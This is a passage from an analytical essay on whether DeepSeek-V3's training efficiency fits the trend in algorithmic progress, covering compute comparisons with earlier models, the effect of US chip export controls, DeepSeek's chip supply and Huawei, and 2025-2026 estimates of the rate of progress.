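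The capability gap is the least certain input. Going by benchmarks, it is close to 1. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave V3 80 points on its quality index, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's latest open source language model competes with GPT-4.5* (2025). But two of the index's four tests were competition mathematics and short programming problems, both strengths of V3. In practical use, Sonnet seemed clearly better. Amodei said so about real-world coding, and TheZvi, in *DeepSeek v3*, accepted that V3 beat GPT-4o on most benchmarks but not that it outperformed Sonnet. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts V3 slightly below Sonnet on engineering tasks.

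If there is no gap and the interval is 7 to 10 months, the expected ratio is only 2.2 to 3.2, which would put V3 ahead of the trend by a factor of up to four. Amodei did not derive his factor of 2 from any measurement, and he warned that a single scaling curve does not capture models' different strengths.

The essay cites the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a precedent. Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and was the better model, yet its price was about a tenth of GPT-4's. This means the price fell by a factor of 6.3 per year, but training costs may not have fallen at the same rate.

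### How the earlier model decides the answer

The test can also run in reverse, to find the rate that a pair of models implies:

$$r = \left(\frac{\text{ratio of training compute}}{g}\right)^{1/t}$$

The table does this for five earlier models, treating each as V3's equal (*g* = 1). The compute figures for the closed models come from Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list of the largest training runs.

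| Earlier model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to V3 | Months before V3 | Implied annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 | 21 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (from test scores) | 11.5 | 7 | about 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (from test scores) | 11 | 6 | about 120 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 | 5 | about 350 |
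| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 | 3 | about 30 |

V3 therefore implies a rate anywhere from 3× to 350× a year, depending on which earlier model it is compared with. Progress looked ordinary to people who had GPT-4 in mind and unprecedented to those who had Llama in mind.

Errors in the compute figures cannot explain a spread this wide. Llama's figure is reliable, since 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta reports. Including attention operations lowers the ratio of Llama's compute to V3's from 11.5 to 10.3, and the annual factor from about 350 to about 270. For Qwen, using the per-token figures in the DeepLearning.AI article *How DeepSeek Did It* lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 1.9 and the annual factor from about 30 to about 13.

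These estimates are unreliable mainly because the intervals are short. Annualising five months of change means raising the ratio to the power 2.4, which magnifies the effect of every peculiarity of the two models. Release dates also show only roughly when a company settled on its methods. Llama's training data runs to the end of 2023 and V3's to July 2024. If we use that seven-month gap instead of five months, the annual factor drops from about 350 to 66. If the methods were a full year apart, it drops to 11.5.

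The comparison with GPT-4 is steadier because it covers 21 months, but it depends on an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI never published. Epoch AI based the estimate on the hardware and the length of the run, and labels it "low-precision". If it is off by a factor of two, the annual factor could be as low as 1.9 or as high as 4.3.

V3 is also a much better model than GPT-4, so treating them as equals understates the progress between them. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, V3 scored 59.1 per cent in DeepSeek's tests, while an updated GPT-4 from January 2024 scored 41.4 in Meta's. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the scores were 75.9 and 64.8. Nobody knows how much compute GPT-4's methods would have needed to reach V3's level. If they would have needed twice what GPT-4 used, the annual factor rises from 2.9 to 4.3. Five times as much would make it about 7, and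 ten times about 11.

Some of V3's lead on those tests comes from post-training, which included training on answers generated by an early R1 model. The 3× estimate covers only pre-training, so a fair adjustment for capability is smaller than the scores suggest. The comparison with GPT-4 still implies a rate of about 3× a year or more, which is on trend if the adjustment is small and well above trend if it is large.

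### Whether Llama was an inefficient baseline

Meta's scaling experiments, reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, found that 405 billion parameters was about the best size for its compute budget. But the design differed little from earlier Llamas, and Meta attributed most of the model's gains to better data and larger scale. The leading closed models may have used compute more efficiently by then. Thompson describes GPT-4, which came out 16 months before Llama 3.1, as a mixture of experts, and Epoch AI expected GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be more efficient than the Llama 3 models.

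DeepSeek's previous model, V2, gives better evidence. It was released in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI used both models to test a method of inferring training compute from benchmark scores. It fitted curves to models with known compute, leaving one out at a time, and then estimated the missing model's compute from its scores. The estimate for V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but DeepSeek had used only 1.0 × 10²⁴, so V2 was 4.6 times as efficient as typical models with similar scores. Llama 3.1 405B was close to typical. The estimates for it were 2.6 × 10²⁵ in one version of the test and 4.6 × 10²⁵ in another, and the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵.

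On these figures, V2 was already about four to seven times as efficient as Llama 3.1 405B before Llama came out. Most of the 11.5-fold difference between Llama and V3 therefore comes from a gap between Meta and DeepSeek that existed before the five months began. That leaves a factor of 1.7 to 3 for the seven months from V2 to V3, or 2.5× to 6.6× a year.

DeepSeek's test results allow a second estimate, which does not depend on benchmark questions. The loss on the Pile, the varied text collection, fell from 0.606 for V2 to 0.548 for V3. Using the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, with its exponent of 0.05:

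(0.606 ÷ 0.548)^(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 7.5.

Matching V3's performance by scaling up V2 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute as V2 used. DeepSeek used only 3.3 times as much, so better methods and data account for the remaining factor of 2.3, equivalent to a gain of about 4× a year. This estimate is sensitive to the scaling exponent, since a value of 0.04 would give nearly 10× a year and a value of 0.06 only a little over 2×.

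Both estimates are rough, but each compares two models from the same company, which avoids the mismatch between Meta and DeepSeek. They are also close to the 3× to 4× given by Epoch AI, Amodei, and Patel and colleagues. That agreement is the best reason to call V3 a point on the trend. It also means that part of what surprised people about V3 was already true of V2, which cost far less than its scores implied, though few people outside the field noticed.

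### Six months behind the US labs

The most important comparison for the trend is with the leading closed models, and it is also the hardest to make. In its essay on R1, Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind companies like OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency. If efficiency improves 3× or 4× a year, six months of progress is a factor of 1.7 to 2. If Epoch's guess is right, a leading US company could have trained a model as good as V3 in December 2024 with roughly half of DeepSeek's compute.

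The essay bases this on a comparison between V3 and the US companies' models, but gives no calculation. A precise calculation would need compute figures that the US companies have not published. The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the table above are not a substitute. Epoch AI inferred them from benchmark scores by assuming that the two models were about as efficient as others with published figures, but their efficiency is what the calculation is supposed to find. If OpenAI had been as far ahead of typical models as DeepSeek was with V2, GPT-4o would have taken about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 2.5 times V3's compute, instead of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ in the table.

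Amodei's remarks about cost provide a partial check. If Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3 and was stronger by a factor of 2, V3's methods were 1.8 to 4.5 times as efficient as the ones Anthropic had used for Sonnet. At 4× a year, that is 5 to 13 months of progress, and 7 to 10 months had passed between the two models. If Anthropic kept improving at the same rate, DeepSeek was somewhere between five months behind it and six months ahead.

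A lag of six months falls just outside this range, but it is possible if the capability gap was wider than 2, as Amodei believed. However, Patel and colleagues wrote that the leading companies had not yet matched some of DeepSeek's innovations. Second Thoughts had raised the possibility that US companies already had similar methods in private, but took Amodei's praise for DeepSeek's engineering as a sign that they did not. DeepSeek could have been ahead in particular techniques, such as compressing the key-value cache, and still behind overall. Without compute figures from the US companies, the six-month lag is an informed guess.

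### What one model can show about a rate

If DeepSeek reported its token count honestly, V3 shows that by December 2024 a developer could reach roughly the level of GPT-4o with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure is an upper bound on the compute required, whatever the closed companies were doing. Comparing V3 with GPT-4 also casts doubt on the slowest estimates of progress. At 1.5× a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have halved in 21 months, but V3 surpassed GPT-4 with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

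But individual models lie far from any average. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from scores was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by up to 5 in bad cases. A chance difference of a factor of 2.2 between two models changes the apparent annual rate by a factor of 1.6 over 21 months, and by a factor of more than six over five months.

People discussed V3 because it was cheap, and they would have paid little attention to an equally good Chinese model that cost as much as Llama. V3 was therefore not a random sample, and the most efficient model of its period will look ahead of a trend line fitted to all models even if the trend has not changed. V3 also could not show that progress was speeding up, because that would take comparable measurements from at least two periods.

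DeepSeek's methods might help the leading companies build better models. Epoch AI expected V3's main techniques, unlike distillation, to keep working at the largest scales and therefore to encourage companies to spend more on compute. But according to a remark from the January meeting in China, relayed by Second Thoughts, methods that save compute on 2,000 chips (about the size of V3's cluster) may not work well on 10,000, where stability matters more.

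## Whether chip export controls caused the efficiency gains

DeepSeek's V2 used less than a quarter of the compute of typical models with similar scores, and V3 built on its design. US export controls explain some of the engineering that kept V3's chips busy, but less of the saving in operations. Most of that saving came from the mixture of experts, a design that is harder to train when connections between chips are slow. A popular explanation for the efficiency gains is that the controls left DeepSeek short of good chips and forced it to find more efficient methods. The public evidence can't rule out that a shortage pushed DeepSeek towards the mixture of experts.

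### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules covered chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia kept selling to China by making the H800, which had slower connections. In October 2023 the US removed connection speed from the criteria, which banned the H800 too. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which Amodei describes as less efficient for training but more efficient for running finished models.

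Only these two rounds of rules had much time to influence V3 and R1. Policy has changed direction several times since. The German broadcaster DW reports that the Commerce Department extended the controls to some model weights and large-scale computing infrastructure in January 2025, but that the Trump administration withdrew that framework in May. The administration also stopped H20 shipments in April and reversed this in July. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* reports that Chinese chipmakers rushed to fill the gap during the freeze. By August, Nvidia could sell the H20 if it gave the US government 15 per cent of the revenue, which Schneider (2025) discusses in *EMERGENCY POD*. In December, President Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 on similar terms, with a 25 per cent share.

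Nvidia's newer B300 was still under export controls in mid-2026. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) includes a June report from the Chinese press that large Chinese technology companies were buying it anyway, increasingly without intermediaries.

### DeepSeek's chips

Liang Wenfeng, who founded both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021. High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s by the time of the first export controls, according to *Liang Wenfeng* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Liang created DeepSeek in 2023 as a separate company for large models. He says in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that many of the fund's original team members had worked on AI.

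DeepSeek added newer chips later. Amodei thinks its H800s probably shipped before the October 2023 ban, and the H20s were legal when he wrote in January 2025. The US had banned exports of the H100 to China since the chip's release, so he concludes that any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

The total is uncertain. Patel and colleagues estimate about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, including all three types. A much lower figure appeared in minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors that leaked in July 2026. Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, for the Chinese news service Yicai, that according to the minutes DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If so, it had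 the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 that spring. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s would exceed that even without the H20s.

DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote, and Bloomberg had not verified the leak either, according to Fortune (2026). But Bloomberg's sources said that Liang paused a new funding round partly because he was frustrated by online reports of his comments, so the leak is unlikely to be a complete invention. The lower figure also fits the sharp rise in DeepSeek's spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. High-Flyer may have kept many of the older chips, or the estimate of 50,000 may have been too high. In either case, DeepSeek may have been shorter of chips in 2024 than Amodei believed.

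ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes Liang, from the leak, as telling investors that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". He did not say which ones, and the remark does not show that DeepSeek trained V3 on them.

### How scarcity could have produced better methods

The H800's slow connections and DeepSeek's limited number of chips could each have changed how the company trained V3. The best source on both is the hardware paper DeepSeek's engineers published in May 2025. Zhao and colleagues explain that NVLink, which connects the eight chips in a server, runs at 400 gigabytes per second on the H800 instead of the H100's 900, "for regulatory compliance". They describe several design choices as responses to the lower speed.

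One was to give up *tensor parallelism* in training. This method splits each layer's calculation across several chips, which have to exchange results constantly. It was inefficient over the slower NVLink.

The engineers also limited each token to experts on four servers, which reduced traffic on InfiniBand, the network between servers. They used the DualPipe schedule to run communication and computation at the same time. Without that overlap, the training run could have taken nearly twice as long.

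The small number of chips may have mattered more. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". At the speed V3's cluster reached, a training run as large as Llama 3.1 405B's would have taken

(3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2,048 × 340 trillion) ≈ 55 million seconds,

or about 21 months. DeepSeek could not have followed Meta's approach on that cluster in any reasonable time. It needed a model that used fewer operations per token, or it had to accept a worse one.

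Liang described the same pressure in July 2024, five months before V3's release, in an interview that the newsletter ChinaTalk translated as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*. He said DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources. He also said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

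In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an unofficial translation from the leaked meeting, Liang is asked where Chinese companies could beat American ones. He names cost, arguing of the American companies that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability".

Meta's behaviour gives some support to the idea that limited access to chips encouraged DeepSeek's efficiency gains. Meta had 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1 and chose a dense model because it was safer. A company with 2,000 chips has more reason to risk a mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI makes a similar point about large training runs in general, noting that a failed experiment costs the richest developers many times more than it costs smaller ones.

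### Which methods depended on the H800

If export controls were the main cause of the efficiency gains, V3's largest savings should come from techniques that address the controls' effects. The table compares the main techniques.

| Technique | Connection to the H800's slow NVLink | Use on unrestricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding tensor parallelism in training | Direct | Limited, since faster NVLink makes tensor parallelism practical |
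| At most four servers per token | Indirect | Yes, it reduces traffic between servers |
| Overlapping communication with computation | Indirect | Yes, for any large mixture of experts |
| 8-bit training | None, apart from less network traffic | Yes, on the H100 and later chips |
| Latent attention | None | Yes, mainly to save memory when running the model |
| Mixture of experts | None, and slow links make it harder | Yes |

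The four-server limit is less specific to the H800 than it looks, because it reduces traffic over InfiniBand, which the H800's designers did not slow down. On paper, NVLink is about four times as fast as InfiniBand on an H800 and nine times as fast on an H100, so sending a token once to each server and forwarding it within the server over NVLink should work even better on an H100.

The engineering most closely tied to the H800 kept the chips from sitting idle, but it too did not reduce the number of operations, so it would not show up in estimates of algorithmic progress that count operations. DeepSeek got about as many useful operations per chip as Meta got from its H100s, which was an achievement on slower hardware but only made up for a handicap.

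The elevenfold difference in operations came from the mixture of experts, which sends far more data between chips than a dense model does. Slow links alone would therefore have given a developer a good reason to choose a dense model. Any argument that the controls caused this gain has to rest on the number of chips DeepSeek could get.

### The case that DeepSeek would have done it anyway

Amodei, whose essay defended the controls, wrote that they were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations and credited talented engineers instead. He reasoned that DeepSeek had not been much more resource-constrained than US companies. The leaked chip count and DeepSeek's 2025 accounts both make that doubtful, but he could still be right that the controls were not the main cause.

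The A100s are a better argument, because High-Flyer bought them before any controls existed and they offered enough computing power for V3's run. At 16-bit precision, 10,000 of them have about one and a half times the peak speed of V3's cluster. Even at a quarter of that peak, they could have done V3's pre-training arithmetic in about seven weeks, roughly as long as the H800s took. This estimate assumes that DeepSeek could have used all of them for one run, and the A100 cannot do 8-bit floating-point training. In the 2024 interview, Liang also said that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use the training cluster without approval, which suggests that computing power was not very scarce there.

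Any company that sells models has a commercial reason to lower their running costs, whether or not its chip supply is restricted. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, it charged about one yuan per million tokens, which the interviewer put at a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut their prices soon afterwards. Liang said DeepSeek still made a small profit at that price.

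According to Liang, latent attention began when a young researcher who was summarising how attention designs had changed over time thought of an alternative, which a team then developed. His account does not mention chips. The lack of hardware may have made the company more willing to fund the work, but the idea seems to have come from curiosity.

Most of the methods in V3 also came from other organisations. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 17 pre-training innovations in V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. He warns that even this share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. Controls on DeepSeek can't have caused the other twelve, though they may have affected how DeepSeek combined them.

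Of Liang's remarks, his 2024 comparison of Chinese and foreign companies is the hardest to reconcile with the scarcity argument. He estimated that the best Chinese companies needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones: twice as much because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. The controls had been in force for 21 months by then. Scarcity may take longer to improve efficiency, but by his estimate it had not yet made Chinese laboratories in general more efficient than their rivals.

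### How much compute new methods require

Scarcity can encourage efficient methods only if a company still has enough compute to develop them. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure how much compute this takes. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier models in the two families. He read the paper that introduced each one, added up the operations used in all its experiments where the paper gave enough detail, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

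Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries because those countries probably have enough hardware already.

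However, the compute requirements are growing. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the number of operations used per innovation rose by 2.5× a year (95 per cent interval 1.9× to 3.4×). If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would still be large enough, but one such project would use nearly a third as much compute as V3's pre-training.

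Barnett counts only published experiments that worked, and he leaves out most of the later testing at larger scale, which can take far more compute than the first demonstration. DeepSeek's test of 8-bit training, for example, took roughly 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 6,000 times as much as the Transformer experiments. He also does not model how researchers behave when compute is scarce, though he thinks they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. His study therefore shows that DeepSeek could innovate despite the controls, but not that the controls made it innovate more.

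In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago asked whether new methods help small models as much as large ones. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, changing one feature at a time and running every version for 50,000 steps. They expressed each gain as a compute multiplier, which is the number of steps the unchanged model took to reach a certain loss divided by the number the changed model took.

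| Change | What it does | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps intermediate values in a stable range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the positions of tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Uses the chip's memory more efficiently | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares keys and values between heads | 0.67 | 0.93 |
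| Sparse attention | Ignores some of the earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The team says the first three changes work at any scale and the last two need scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an essay by one of the team, gives the model's size as 165 million parameters and highlights the combined gain of 3.5×. But that gain comes from the smaller model, and the larger one gained only 1.8×. Methods that supposedly do not depend on scale lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size.

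The evidence on methods that need scale is weaker still. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, pointed out that multi-query attention is meant to make a model more efficient to run, not to lower its training loss. The same objection applies to sparse attention, which is mainly useful for long texts. The team did not test a mixture of experts. It estimated from other people's results that this design cuts compute by a factor of 7 to 11 and that the Transformer had cut it by a factor of 20 to 50. From these estimates, it concluded that the largest advances depend on scale. The figure of 11 is the ratio of compute between Llama 3.1 405B and V3, which also reflects other differences between the two models.

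Even so, other research supports the idea that large advances need large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data, both of which save more compute in larger training runs. Josephson infers that export controls will slow progress, because a company without much compute will struggle to discover and test such methods. He acknowledges a counterargument from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks researchers can extrapolate from small experiments.

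Barnett and Josephson reach different conclusions partly because Barnett counts each innovation once, while Josephson gives more weight to those that save the most compute. If a few large advances account for most of the savings, a country could develop half of all innovations on eight chips and still miss most of the progress. V3 fits neither view perfectly. DeepSeek got mixtures of experts, a method that favours scale, to work with about 2,000 chips, but Google and others had already shown that the method was worth trying.

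### Whether scarcity helps overall

A shortage can make a company try harder to save compute and still leave it worse off. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether companies with little compute could make up for a tenfold disadvantage through efficiency. It gave the example of Anthropic, which spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

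Epoch AI accepts that a shortage of chips encourages risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. But richer companies can run more experiments, and they gain more from methods that improve with scale. They also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of chips.

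Companies with less compute can copy methods from rivals with more, but those rivals can copy them too, especially when the smaller company publishes as much as DeepSeek does. By the time a follower has finished a three-month training run with a newly copied method, the leader has moved on to newer ones. Epoch AI thinks only distillation clearly favours the follower, and it doubts that distillation saves enough compute to close the gap. Overall, it thinks efficiency probably cannot offset a tenfold gap in compute, though it calls its evidence "pretty limited" and does not rule out a breakthrough.

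This makes it unlikely that the controls helped DeepSeek on balance. Hardware can make a large difference. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network connecting V3's chips limits text generation to about 67 tokens per second per user, even under ideal conditions. With Nvidia's GB200 system, whose links are 18 times as fast, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. DeepSeek's engineers had already done a great deal to reduce communication between chips, and software could not have closed that gap.

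### Huawei and China's computing capacity in 2026

In January 2025 Amodei expected Chinese chips to remain uncompetitive for some time. By mid-2026 DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei. According to Zhang, the leaked minutes describe Huawei's 950 SuperPod, a system of many linked chips, as comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. The minutes cite production capacity as the main constraint. Liang was trying to reassure investors, so he may have overstated the quality of Huawei's systems, but he had less reason to exaggerate the supply problem.

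Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk notes that this was fewer than Huawei sold to the larger internet companies. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek was buying the chips mainly to support a Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

China's laboratories have adapted to the chip shortage, which Alvin Wang Graylin calls "a managed condition rather than a crisis" in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). He counts the engineering time spent adapting models to Chinese chips as part of the burden. That work is a direct response to the controls, but it does not reduce the compute needed to train a model. Some of the effort spent coping with the shortage therefore goes into problems that a company with enough Nvidia chips would not have.

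According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies and got comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. If that ratio refers to training, a good part of it is ordinary catch-up. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year would account for a factor of three to five over that lag, leaving a factor of about four to seven for DeepSeek's own efficiency, distillation and everything else. Experts interviewed by DW thought newer Chinese models had narrowed or even closed the gap on some tests, so the lag may be shorter than Liang suggested.

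Liang also attributed every difference between China and the US, including in talent, to computing resources. Yet in The Low Down's transcript he says the gap in post-training comes mainly from high-quality labelled data and has little to do with money. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling, and he thought they mostly needed time. He was raising money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage.

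### What would separate the explanations

DeepSeek did not exist before the first controls in October 2022, so nobody can compare its methods before and after them. Other companies provide a rough comparison. Alibaba, under the same controls, trained Qwen2.5 72B as a dense model in 2024, using more than twice V3's compute. Meta, under no such controls, switched in 2025 to a mixture of experts, which is V3's main compute-saving design. So the controls did not force every Chinese company to choose that design, and an American company chose it without them. These are only two companies, and Alibaba may have had many more chips than DeepSeek.

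DeepSeek's internal records would be much better evidence. They could show how many chips it tried to buy in 2023, and whether its engineers chose a mixture of experts because they expected to get too few. Records from the leading US companies would help too. If OpenAI or Anthropic had equally efficient methods by late 2024, chip scarcity was not necessary for developing them.

An outside company with H100s could test part of this question by training a model similar to V3 with and without the four-server limit and the overlapping schedule. DeepSeek has already released the code that V3 uses to send tokens between experts. If the savings were nearly as large as on H800s, these methods would have been worth developing even without the controls. The test would not show whether DeepSeek would have chosen a dense model if it had had more chips.

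DeepSeek's chip purchases in 2026 may provide a test of whether scarcity drove its efficiency gains. If it did, the gains should slow relative to other companies' as DeepSeek's supply of chips grows. If they continue at the same pace, its engineers and commercial incentives are the likelier cause. The comparison will be imperfect because DeepSeek is also adapting its software to Huawei's chips and still has far less compute than the leading US companies.

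## Late 2025 and 2026: new estimates of the rate of progress

Epoch AI and Amodei described V3 as ordinary in early 2025 because they assumed algorithmic progress of 3× or 4× a year. The 3× came from text-prediction results through 2023, and the 4× was a guess. Researchers have since re-estimated the rate using newer models and a wider range of tests. Their central estimates range from about 2.5× to about 60× a year, so V3 is ahead of the trend by some estimates and far behind it by others.

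### Estimates from test scores

Most tests of language models become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to follow progress over a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumed that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

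Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of test *b*, α controls how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models have scores on overlapping sets of tests, the fit can rank two models that have no test in common. The estimated capabilities are 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5.

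The next step relates capability to training compute, *F*:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + q_m$$

The constant *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *q* measures the quality of a model's methods and data. If *q* rises by Δ*q* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*q*/*k*). The team estimated *k* from families of models that share their methods and differ mainly in size. It averages 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama. Among the most capable models, *q* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

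The weak point is *k*, because it is estimated from only twelve models and the three generations give different values. The estimated rate of progress is 4× a year using Llama 2 and 20× using Llama 3.1. Extra compute improved capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so better methods must account for more of the progress in the calculation. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it, and also tried other ways of handling the same data.

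| Method | Annual rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *k* from the three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| *k* from all models, progress among the most capable | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| *k* from all models, progress among the most efficient | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| Regression of capability on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct tracking of the compute needed at ten capability levels | 10× | 2–400× |

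The second and third rows are probably too low. Newer models tend to be larger and also to have better methods, so fitting a slope through all of them counts some of the gains from methods as gains from compute. The regression has the same problem, since compute and release date rise together. Direct tracking depends on a handful of models at each level, so its estimates can be badly wrong. In an example from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would be an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times, a year. The comparison between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B has a milder form of this problem.

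Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The rate of algorithmic progress is then what remains of the horizon's growth after subtracting the part due to compute:

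$$\frac{d\ln A}{dt} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} - \frac{d\ln F}{dt}$$

*Y* is the horizon, *A* is the efficiency of the methods, and ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1 per cent, which the team put at about 0.45. In round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 log units a year, which requires effective compute to grow by 1.19 ÷ 0.454 ≈ 2.6 log units. If training compute grows 4× a year, it supplies 1.4 of these, and the other 1.2 must come from better methods, whose efficiency therefore has to grow a little over 3× a year. Using its own data, the team estimated 3.5×, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9× to 37×.

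This estimate includes some of the gains from post-training, which the 2024 estimate left out. But ε comes from only two model families, Qwen2.5 and, again, Llama 3.1. The team also excluded Chinese models from the trend data, so neither V3 nor R1 influenced the result.

Some evidence suggests that the trend changed before V3. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. These rates reflect growth in compute as well as efficiency, and the method used to detect the change also found an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. Still, if progress was faster in 2024, a rate fitted to data ending in 2023 underestimates how much progress to expect by the time of V3.

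### How quickly other models undercut V3 and R1

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, who published it in December 2025. Scher measured catch-up progress directly by combining Epoch AI's compute figures with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each score threshold (5, 10 and so on), Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to show how fast the required compute fell.

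| Score of at least | First model in the data | Period | Models setting the line | Annual fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | GPT-4 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 – July 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 5 | 16.6× |
| 35 | DeepSeek-R1 | January – September 2025 | 5 | 25.9× |
| 40 | DeepSeek-R1 | January – September 2025 | 6 | 16.5× |
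| 45 | Grok 3 | February – September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |

The median over all the groups is 16× a year. An average weighted towards the groups Scher trusted more is 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an 80 per cent range from 2× to 200×. Epoch AI lists this guess alongside the other estimates in a 2026 essay.

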